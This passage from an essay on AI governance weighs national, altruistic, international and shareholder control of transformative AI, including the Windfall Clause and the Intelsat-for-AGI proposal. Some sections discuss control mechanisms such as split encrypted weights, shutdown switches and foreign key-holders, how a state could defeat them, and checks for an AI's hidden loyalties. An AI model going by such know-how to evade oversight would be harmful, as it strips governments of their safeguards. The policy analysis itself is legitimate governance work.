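Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That helps Sanders less than it might seem. His bill went to committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later step. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, and Trump could veto a new version. Sanders also now has another priority, a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He plans to reintroduce it next year,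 according to HotNews' *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which relays an Axios report.

### When the regulator owns the shares

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doesn't think the federal government can stay neutral toward AI companies if it owns part of them, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give Washington a reason to help that company grow, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

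Sanders's fund would have a much stronger reason to oppose safety rules that lower AI companies' value. Suppose a new rule delayed the next generation of models and cut the companies' value by a tenth. The fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Some voters might then oppose a rule they would otherwise have supported. This is a problem for the democratic case for national control, because citizens who get part of their income from AI have a financial reason to accept risks that foreigners would share.

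Nvidia is an example of how the conflict could arise. In December members of Congress were examining whether its chips had reached China in violation of American export controls. If the government had already owned a tenth of the company, a severe penalty would have cost the Treasury money.

Sanders answers that an owner with votes can stop a dangerous project without waiting for a new law. That could work if the commissioners cared more about safety than about the size of the payments. The bill requires them to pursue both public safety and financial solvency, but doesn't rank one above the other.

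Taxes would avoid part of the problem. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, which is a bit like owning a non-voting share in every profitable company. It benefits when profits grow, but by the same amount whichever company earns them, so it lacks a shareholder's incentive to favour its own companies over their rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. That would spread the income without changing who makes the decisions.

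The policy analyst Adam Thierer has a broader objection to government control. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the law should usually deal with problems as they appear. Officials who must approve each use in advance will tend to block good ideas along with bad ones. If a national project decided who could use the best models, a teacher might never get to try an unusual idea for a tutoring program, and nobody would notice the loss to pupils.

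Thierer allows exceptions where there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and supporters of national control think superintelligence is one because it might do damage that nobody could repair. His argument is more persuasive about civilian products, but Aschenbrenner and Sanders would both leave those to private companies, though Sanders would make the public half-owner.

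### May a government favour its own citizens?

Most of these plans would give the money to Americans. Whether that is unfair depends on what a government owes to foreigners.

The British political philosopher David Miller defends some favouritism towards compatriots. In *On Nationality* (1995) he argued that members of a nation have special duties to one another, somewhat as members of a family do. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) he argued that people everywhere are entitled to a minimum set of basic human rights, but not to an equal share of the world's wealth. He thinks nations should largely live with the results of their own choices about schools, saving and research. On this view, a US government that had done its part to secure the global minimum could spend the rest of its AI income at home.

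Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, disagreed in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He started from John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. Rawls had imagined the members of a single society, but Beitz argued that people should also not know which country they belong to. They would then refuse to let the luck of living above an oil field decide who is rich. Beitz also argued that trade and investment tie countries into a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's rule that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off should apply to the whole world. If Beitz is right, being born in the country where OpenAI has its headquarters gives a person no better claim to the gains from AI than being born in Chad.

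Miller could answer that AI, unlike oil, had to be created, and that American universities, investors and laws helped to create it. But people in many countries supplied the writing, labour and minerals that went into it. The more of AI's value comes from abroad, the less Miller's argument about national responsibility can justify keeping the gains at home.

A duty to help compatriots first doesn't include permission to endanger other people. A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons and not for his neighbour's, but he may not drive through a crowd to get his daughter to a lesson on time. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Even if an American project carried only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths outside the United States would be nearly 80 million, and about 96 percent of the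 people at risk would have had no vote.

Supporters of a national project could argue that it would make everyone safer, because someone less careful would otherwise build the same technology. If so, foreigners are better off with the project. But the government making this judgement would also stand to gain from going ahead, which is a good reason to let other countries examine the evidence. Payments abroad could compensate foreigners for lost jobs or smaller accidents but not for extinction, so foreigners have a stronger claim to a say over the risk than to payment. A private company that took the same risk would owe them the same, and voters in its own country would have less say than they would over a national project.

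## The case for an altruistic project, and the objection that it answers to no one

An altruistic project has no voters, so it has no electoral reason to prefer a pensioner in Ohio to one in Jakarta. The case for letting such a project control transformative AI has three steps:

- A project that doesn't depend on a national electorate can count foreigners equally with everyone else.
- The people who build the AI can choose what it aims at and who receives the profits.
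- If those people sincerely want to benefit everyone, they could therefore share more widely than any national government would.

The conclusion is only that they could. Whether they would depends on who ends up running the project, whether those people stick to their intentions, who succeeds them, and whether they are right about what is good for people.

### The common good principle

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. He wanted its top goal to be philanthropic, and argued that every human, and probably many animals, should get a significant share of the benefits. If the benefits were vast, he thought, the exact division might not matter much, because even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. That is plausible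 for income and medicine but less so for power, since a tiny share of control over the future may amount to none.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The requirement that these ideals be widely shared matters because a founder could sincerely believe that everyone would benefit from converting to the founder's religion. Bostrom thought that researchers and companies could adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and that governments might later make it law. A company could still make money under the principle, for example by letting its shareholders keep all profits up to a trillion dollars a year and distributing only the excess to humanity.

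Nothing in the principle requires a private project. A government could adopt it too, if its voters would let it.

### How Yudkowsky hoped to keep the programmers' wishes out

If a few people choose the aims of a superintelligence, they may impose their own idea of a good life on everyone else, even if they are kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the programmers should leave the choice to humanity.

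By a person's volition, Yudkowsky means roughly what they would want if they understood the situation. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow his volition. The AI would do something similar for the whole species:

- It would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed.
- It would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together".
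- It would look for wishes on which these predictions agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.
- If the predictions were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down safely.

The AI would then use the result to work out what should replace this procedure. The replacement might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Yudkowsky was still revising the rules for weighing wishes while writing the essay.

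Under the proposal, programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else. They could not adjust the procedure once it was running; Yudkowsky considered such adjustments a way of taking over the world. But they could switch it off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. If the first design failed, they could try another, but he would allow only about three attempts, because people who keep trying designs until they like the outcome are choosing the outcome themselves.

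He tested the idea by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He wouldn't want them to write their own principles into it, so he concluded that he shouldn't write in his. He would not even include a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten.

This procedure would greatly reduce the programmers' discretion but not eliminate it. Someone has to decide what counts as "knowing more", and whether to include the wishes of infants or chimpanzees. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to permanently different futures, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Outsiders would also have to trust that the team had installed it and not a procedure that favoured the team.

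The procedure also does not guarantee that everyone benefits. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice, even after extrapolation, and that the other 80 percent might vote to exclude them. He called this a real possibility but refused to design the procedure to prevent it, which left the off switch as the only protection.

Under the proposal, people would also influence the future through an AI's predictions about them rather than by voting. A person who objected to the outcome might not get an explanation, since Yudkowsky suggested that it could be appropriate for the AI to stay silent. He thought that people should work out their own philosophies, and that an AI that argued with them would do harm.

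Nobody yet knows how to build such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with complicated goals.

### Hibbard's case for democratic control

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubted that programmers would get to choose an AI's purpose. Hibbard (2003), responding in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to earlier guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute, expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. Researchers might want to serve humanity, but they would work for these organisations, sell them their ideas or have the ideas seized. A corporation would then build an AI for profit, and a government would build one for political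 and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests. He wanted a regulator to monitor AI development.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied a day later, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that someone with such deep understanding would use it for something "small and mean". People who tried to build a superintelligence for profit or conquest without that understanding would lose control of it and destroy the world and themselves. He therefore feared mistakes much more than conflicts of interest. He also did not expect politicians to prevent the mistakes, writing in another message that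 month that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows" (Yudkowsky, 2003).

In his reply, Hibbard (2003) pointed out that officials already regulate nuclear power, which is also difficult and dangerous. He claimed that AI would certainly be unsafe without regulation, but not that regulation would make it safe.

Hibbard's prediction about who would own the AI has held up better. The leading companies have enormous computing budgets and adjust their models' behaviour partly for commercial reasons, without anything like the understanding that Yudkowsky thought they would need. But Yudkowsky was writing about AI that improves itself very suddenly. He granted that if AI arrived gradually, and officials could understand what they were voting on, the question might be one of ordinary politics. AI has so far arrived gradually enough for governments to argue about it, though automated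 research could change that.

Hibbard (2005) later criticized Yudkowsky's new proposal in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge. He also asked what would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence with different aims while Yudkowsky's followers stayed out of politics. If the institute did build one first, he expected the US government to take over its project and threaten the staff with prison. He cited as a precedent the government's treatment of the computer scientist George Davida, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

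These are serious problems for the second step of the case for an altruistic project, which is that the builders can choose the aims. However, Hibbard's remedy is also incomplete, because he wanted regulation to protect all humans, but an elected government is chosen by only some of them. American voters might force a company to serve Americans and be happy for it to overcharge everyone else.

### Whether good intentions would last

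Outsiders can't easily tell which projects are sincere, partly because insincere ones also gain from seeming altruistic. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38 percent lower than firms with a poor one. A founder who cared only about money would therefore have a good reason to talk about benefiting humanity. Also, a founder who stops whenever the work looks dangerous will probably fall behind competitors, so whoever runs the leading project is likely to be someone who kept going.

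A sincere founder might also change their mind. Promising to give away a trillion dollars is easy before the company has any revenue. Once the money arrives, the founder may decide that it would do more good if the company spent it on staying ahead of a less scrupulous rival. That might be true, but the founder could give the same reason for not sharing for as long as there is a rival.

Voters choose a president's successor, but if the founder of an altruistic project retires, dies or is forced out by the board, a few directors or investors might choose the next head, and they needn't share the founder's aims. One remedy is to build those aims into the AI itself. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would have no reason to replace it, since doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. Such an AI could follow the founder's intentions more closely than any human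 successor, but it would also preserve the founder's mistakes.

Even people who sincerely want to help everyone can disagree about how. Hibbard wanted AIs to start by valuing simple measures of human happiness and to develop a richer understanding from there. Yudkowsky thought an AI that learned from people's smiles might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence could surely tell people from dolls and drawings. At least one of them was wrong about something that could have mattered a great deal.

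A project could also make smaller mistakes, such as giving free tutoring to families who most need malaria nets. Governments make mistakes like that too, but citizens harmed by them can vote against the minister responsible.

These doubts compound, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance that the founders are sincere is 70 percent, that they stay so 80 percent, that their successors agree with them 70 percent, and that they are right about what helps people 80 percent. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of all four is about 31 percent. A foreigner who cared only about income might still prefer those odds to a government that sent a twentieth of the gains abroad. But even if all four conditions were certain to hold, foreigners would have no power over the project.

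### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that lack of power is a wrong in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that one person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they ever do. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit holds that the slave isn't free even if the master never uses the whip, because the slave still has to keep the master in a good mood and has no remedy if that mood changes.

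Suppose an AI project sent every household in the world $10,000 a year, and many families came to depend on the money. They would have good reason to be careful what they said about the project, even if it had never cut anyone off. Proof that its leaders were perfectly benevolent wouldn't fully answer Pettit's objection, because the families would still depend on those leaders' goodwill. They would need some control over the project, such as a right to appeal its decisions to someone who could overturn them.

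Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, makes a related criticism of philanthropy in *Just Giving* (2018). A large foundation uses private wealth to pursue public purposes that the donor chooses. Voters can't remove its trustees, and the people best placed to criticise it often want its money. In the United States, taxpayers also bear part of the cost, because donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

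Reich describes how John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910. Critics objected to giving one man's fortune so much public influence. Rockefeller's advisers offered to cap the foundation's assets at $100 million and to let a group that included the president and the chief justice veto its trustees, but Congress still didn't grant the charter. New York State granted one in 1913 without those limits.

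Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can pay for long experiments that neither companies nor politicians would risk, and that the public can then adopt the ones that work. This is a reasonable defence of having many foundations, each much smaller than the state. It would hardly apply to a single project that controlled most of the economy, since the public might have no way to reject its experiments.

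Supporters of an altruistic project can reply that a foreign government would also dominate people who can't hold it to account. A farmer in Malawi can't vote out the US president or the head of an AI company, and a president who has promised to put Americans first might not treat the farmer well. For the farmer, then, the complaint about domination applies to both projects, and the altruistic one at least has better intentions. The reply doesn't work for Americans, because they can vote for their own government.

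The reply may understate how much power foreigners have over a company. Brazil can fine a company's local subsidiary or block its service, which is far easier than punishing the United States. But Malawi's government can bargain with Washington through treaties and alliances. Most countries can probably influence a company that needs foreign customers and has no army more easily than they can influence a superpower, but they would lose most of that influence over either one if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

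The choice would also change how many people have any control. Moving from a democratic national project to an altruistic one would treat Americans and Malawians more equally, but partly by taking away Americans' votes without giving Malawians any.

### The Windfall Clause

A contract could give outsiders something to enforce. O’Keefe and colleagues, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, developed Bostrom's suggestion about trillion-dollar profits into a detailed proposal. An AI company would bind itself to donate a rising share of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates below are their illustration:

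| Annual profit before tax, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. If the company's profit is *p* percent of gross world product, it owes 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of gross world product when *p* is between 1 and 10, and 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10) percent when *p* is above 10.

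O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume gross world product will be $268 trillion. Under the clause, the company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total of $488 billion is just under a tenth of its profit, or about $50 for each person in a world of 10 billion. A company whose profits equalled a tenth of the world economy would donate about 18 percent of them. The clause would raise large sums for charity but leave most of the profit to shareholders and tax authorities.

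The clause's main advantage over a tax is that the money could be spent in any country. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a national tax to benefit mostly the taxing country's citizens, and the companies that earn windfalls will probably be in rich countries. They accept that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

#### Whether a court would enforce it

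The company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. American courts generally favour enforcing promises to charities. Some states, including California and New York, enforce such a promise only if someone has acted on it, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would meet that requirement.

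Shareholders might sue to stop the payments. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must act in the company's interests, and courts allow charitable gifts only if they are reasonable. As a guide, judges look at the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, which was 10 percent of taxable income when the proposal appeared. A windfall payment could far exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion but were worth far less when the company granted them.

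By their estimate, the promise would also have been fairly cheap. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. With future costs discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise would have cost it about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The expected cost is much higher for a company that expects success soon. If it has a 20 percent chance of owing the same sum every year, starting in five years, the expected cost is about $576 billion, nearly 900 times as much. Directors would find that much harder to defend as ordinary corporate generosity. Anthropic and OpenAI may have more freedom than most companies to make such a commitment, because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

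A company might also look for ways around the contract. Moving profits to a subsidiary wouldn't work if the clause covered the whole corporate group. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed would produce a large profit, and the clause would apply to that profit too. But a company with more than 1 percent of the world's income might be able to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor shares in the company, and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. They admit that no contract can be completely safe from a party that powerful.

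The clause would do little about domination. The distributor's shares would carry no votes, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that control of the AI would stay in private hands. Ordinary people would also depend on the distributor to sue for them and spend the money well, unless the contract gave them rights of their own. The proposal mentions electing some of the people who decide how to spend the money and letting individuals challenge those decisions in court, but it leaves the choice open.

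#### Uptake

OpenAI helped fund the research, and O'Keefe was working there when the report came out. Even so, no leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause since 2020. OpenAI limited its early investors' returns, but through its corporate structure rather than a windfall clause.

A company that signs alone may also have trouble raising money, because investors can get a larger share of any windfall from a rival that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and tentatively suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. They also note that managers who do their duty to shareholders should be less willing to sign as a windfall becomes more likely. The companies most willing to sign may therefore be those least likely to earn a windfall.

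## The case for international control or worldwide shareholding

The Windfall Clause would give foreigners money but almost no control. Two other kinds of proposal are meant to provide both. In a joint project, several governments would own the AI and vote on how to use it. Under worldwide shareholding, people and governments in any country could buy shares in the company that builds it.

### Who would own "Intelsat for AGI"

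MacAskill sets out a plan for a joint project, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It would have nine founding members: five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

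The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise have done. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. MacAskill would divide the equity like this:

| Who holds the shares | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
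| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% | Countries only |

A country would be in good standing if it hadn't attacked a member or trained very large models without the project's permission. It wouldn't have to join or pay anything. It would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the models and the right to trade in AI products. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of any newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

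Half of the 10 percent would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If the project paid out $500 billion a year and every country was in good standing, the American share would come to about $765 per person, and the other founders would get about $180 per person. Malawi would get about $9 per person and India about $3, while Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get more than $10,000 per person. But the founders would have paid for their shares, so part of the $765 would be a return on taxes Americans had already paid.

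A country's votes would not change with its population. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's note on world government that AI might let countries grow their populations very quickly, perhaps with digital people, and that a country could then seize power by outgrowing the others. They also reject one vote per country, because people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American.

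### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could make these alone, and the other countries could never outvote it. The draft treaty lists the major decisions that would need wider agreement:

- which company builds the AI, and whether companies may own and sell the results
- limits on the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave
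- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- which countries may join, and which are in good standing
- how to enforce or amend the treaty

The list doesn't include the size and timing of training runs or the prices customers pay. The treaty would also require members to get the project's approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would let the project change that threshold. These powers aren't on the list either, so the United States could apparently approve a large training run by an American company and refuse one by a German company. The American company would still have to accept checks that its model couldn't automate AI research.

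MacAskill describes two different rules for major decisions. The body of the note requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

Dropping the second test could give the United States complete control. Its 52 percent of the votes would be nearly 15 points short of the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty, and all the other founders together have about that much. But companies and individuals could buy up to 23 percent of the equity as non-voting shares. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have two-thirds of them once more than 22 percent of the equity was non-voting, and could then amend the treaty by itself. MacAskill writes that the United States gets 52 percent of the votes, so he presumably wants to fix its share at that level, but this would have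 to be written into the treaty.

The founders' test also matters for one of his main arguments. He thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is very unlikely to want that. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator. The chance that at least five of them do is less than one in a thousand. But if one country has 52 percent of the votes, its leader decides every ordinary question, and the risk is back to 10 percent. The coalition therefore reduces the risk only for decisions that need other founders' agreement.

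### How the original Intelsat divided votes

MacAskill and Hadshar describe Intelsat's origins in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a jointly owned network that served poor countries would be a bigger one. In 1964 it set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

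Members' votes in the global communications satellite system depended on their expected use of it, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions. The treaty's annex, printed in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), lists the United States at 61 percent, Britain at 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany at 6.1 percent each.

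The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote, but 14 kinds of decision needed its votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as a budget or a launch for the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. On those matters, the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

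New members would reduce everyone's share, but the treaty capped the newcomers' total at 17 percent, so the United States would always keep just over half. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. These terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT, the private American company that had managed Intelsat, also lost that role. In 2001, with the Cold War over and competition growing, Intelsat's members privatised it.

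MacAskill's draft similarly promises permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States agreed to renegotiate Intelsat's terms when everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, so it was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that Washington might be less willing to make this trade if American dominance in AI were growing. An intelligence explosion would also make the promise easier to ignore, because five years after AGI the other members might have nothing left to bargain with.

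### Other joint projects

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want only one institution in the world to be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban large training runs everywhere else and stop exporting AI chips to countries that stayed out. Any country could join, and the members would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

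This would include many more people than MacAskill's founding group, which represents less than a tenth of humanity. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for an equitable share and no voting rule, and they leave aside whether the plan is politically feasible. They also expect to limit who takes part in the most advanced research, for security reasons. A small member might therefore receive the medicines while knowing little about what else the consortium was building.

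Other writers have called for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European laboratory where many countries share the cost of particle accelerators too expensive for any one of them. CERN produces knowledge and has no profits to divide, so it is little guide to who should get an AI project's income. Its accelerators also have little military use, unlike AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this difference serious, because rivals can work together on physics much more easily than on a technology each fears the other will use against it.

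Belfield prefers to model the project on the F-35 fighter programme. Its partner countries fall into three tiers, based partly on how much they pay, and those in higher tiers get more of the technology and get it sooner. In the AI version, the United States would work with allied governments and leading companies, but it would make the decisions itself and probably wouldn't hold votes. The data centres would be on American soil, under American security. Allies could object, or withdraw if Washington ignored them.

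Under this plan, an ally's power would depend on how much the project needed the resources that the ally could withdraw. The Netherlands might have considerable influence even without a vote, because its chipmaking equipment would be hard to replace. A country that contributed only money would have less influence.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy (which Belfield takes to include sharing the benefits broadly). It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings, which are one researcher's judgement, also place a private project above a national one on resistance to misuse, mainly because a national project would concentrate so much power.

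### Bostrom's worldwide shareholders

Worldwide shareholding could begin without a treaty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that the present arrangement of private companies under government regulation is already fairly close to his proposal. He would open the companies to investors everywhere and protect those investors from governments. He doesn't say whether there should be one AGI company or several.

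In his main example, an American company sells several classes of shares. All earn profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and founders might get some class C shares. Foreigners, including rival governments, could invest up to perhaps 20 percent per country.

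The numbers of votes are only illustrations, but they show how much shares of income and power could differ. If a company had 99 million class A shares and 1 million class C shares, the class C holders would get 1 percent of the profits and 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

Income from the shares would depend on how much people could afford to invest. Sanders's estimate implies that the largest American AI companies are worth $14 trillion. At that value, if they paid out $500 billion a year, a $1,000 investment would earn about $36 a year. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have little influence, but thinks they would have even less under a national project, which he estimates would also be somewhat more unequal.

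#### Protecting the shareholders

A very profitable AI company would tempt its own government to seize it. Bostrom thinks it might be more vulnerable than a weapons manufacturer, because it would employ few people for its size and might get the blame for mass unemployment. He suggests several protections:

- Governments would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it.
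- The company would place some of its data centres abroad, where the American government couldn't easily take them.
- Foreign governments would hold cryptographic keys. The data centres would keep running only while enough of these governments regularly sent a signal.
- Politicians and wealthy people in many countries would own shares and therefore have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

The American government could still regulate the company, tax it normally and stop it from deploying a dangerous model. Replying to readers, Bostrom called this a dual veto, because a risky project could go ahead only if both the company and its host government wanted it to. A national project would need only the government's approval.

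But foreigners would hold neither of these vetoes, only their keys and whatever votes their shares carried. A veto also can't make anyone share. If the company wanted to sell Indonesia a cheap medical model and Washington objected, the dual veto would keep the model from Indonesian patients.

### What each side says against the other

Bostrom thinks a joint government project would take too long to set up if AGI is near. It would need a lot of public money, existing AI companies would probably oppose it, and it might fall behind them. An international staff would also make it harder to keep secrets. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could be reason enough to reject the idea.

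The original Intelsat is some evidence that an international AI project needn't be slow. Its members signed their first agreement two years after Congress passed the law that began the process. They moved that quickly partly because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later. But European governments also knew they couldn't build a rival system, so they had little choice but to accept most of what the United States wanted. In negotiations over AI, countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment might hold out longer.

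MacAskill admits that starting with so few countries is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. His only defense is that it may be the one feasible way to get some international control. Including everyone might also cause problems. He and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

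The main objection to worldwide shareholding is that richer investors would have more votes. A project open to every investor could still answer mostly to Americans, Europeans and a few large funds. Bostrom also concedes that governments might see an official collaboration as more legitimate than a company based in another country, and that the host country would normally collect most of the company's taxes. The United States could therefore gain a good deal from a company owned mostly by foreigners.

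One reader of Bostrom's paper objected to giving enormous fortunes to founders and early investors who, in that reader's view, had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom answered that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, for example by an extra 10 percent above $1 trillion, as long as the rate didn't approach 100 percent. Another reader feared that the people running a company would build a superintelligence that benefits them at other shareholders' expense. Bostrom replied that officials abuse their positions too, so this isn't a reason to prefer governments. That is fair, but it also means that owning shares doesn't protect people from a company's insiders.

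MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but says he is sure many details of his plan are wrong. He worries that such an unusual organisation might make bad decisions, become too bureaucratic or concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he and his colleagues don't currently plan to take most of this work further. They haven't rejected the idea, but nobody at Forethought is now resolving the contradictions in the draft treaty.

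### Would an American majority differ from national control?

The United States would run MacAskill's project day to day much as it would run a national one. The proposal deliberately gives other countries influence over only a few decisions. Forethought expects this to bring most of the benefits of an international project, and it also makes the United States more likely to agree.

If the founders' test remained, those few decisions could matter more than all the rest. A president who wanted the AI's personal loyalty would need the consent of at least five other governments, whereas in a national project a handful of frightened or ambitious officials might be enough. Foreign governments would also have reason to examine the AI for hidden loyalties. Without the founders' test, foreigners might get income and access from the project but have no more power over it than over a national project.

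All this assumes that the United States keeps its commitments. If it proves technically possible, MacAskill would divide the encrypted weights among the nine founding countries so that six of them would be needed to unlock the weights. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

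These measures would give the other founders power at first. If the United States left, the remaining eight could unlock the weights and keep running the model in their half of the data centres. The United States couldn't unlock the weights without help from five others. But once the founders had unlocked a model for use in Texas, the American government might be able to copy the working version or disable the switches. It would probably also have most of the engineers, since the possible contractors MacAskill mentions are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

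The allies could retaliate by withholding chips and the machines that make them. Belfield suggests that they might threaten to start a rival project, though some depend on American military protection and might not dare. The threat to withhold chips would also weaken once the United States had enough to build AGI. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

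American courts might not help the allies either. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and other countries then have no remedy in those courts. Bostrom considers property rights safer than treaties, because the constitutional right to compensation for seized property also covers foreigners. The United States has cut off partners before, including when it ended Britain's access to nuclear technology in 1946.

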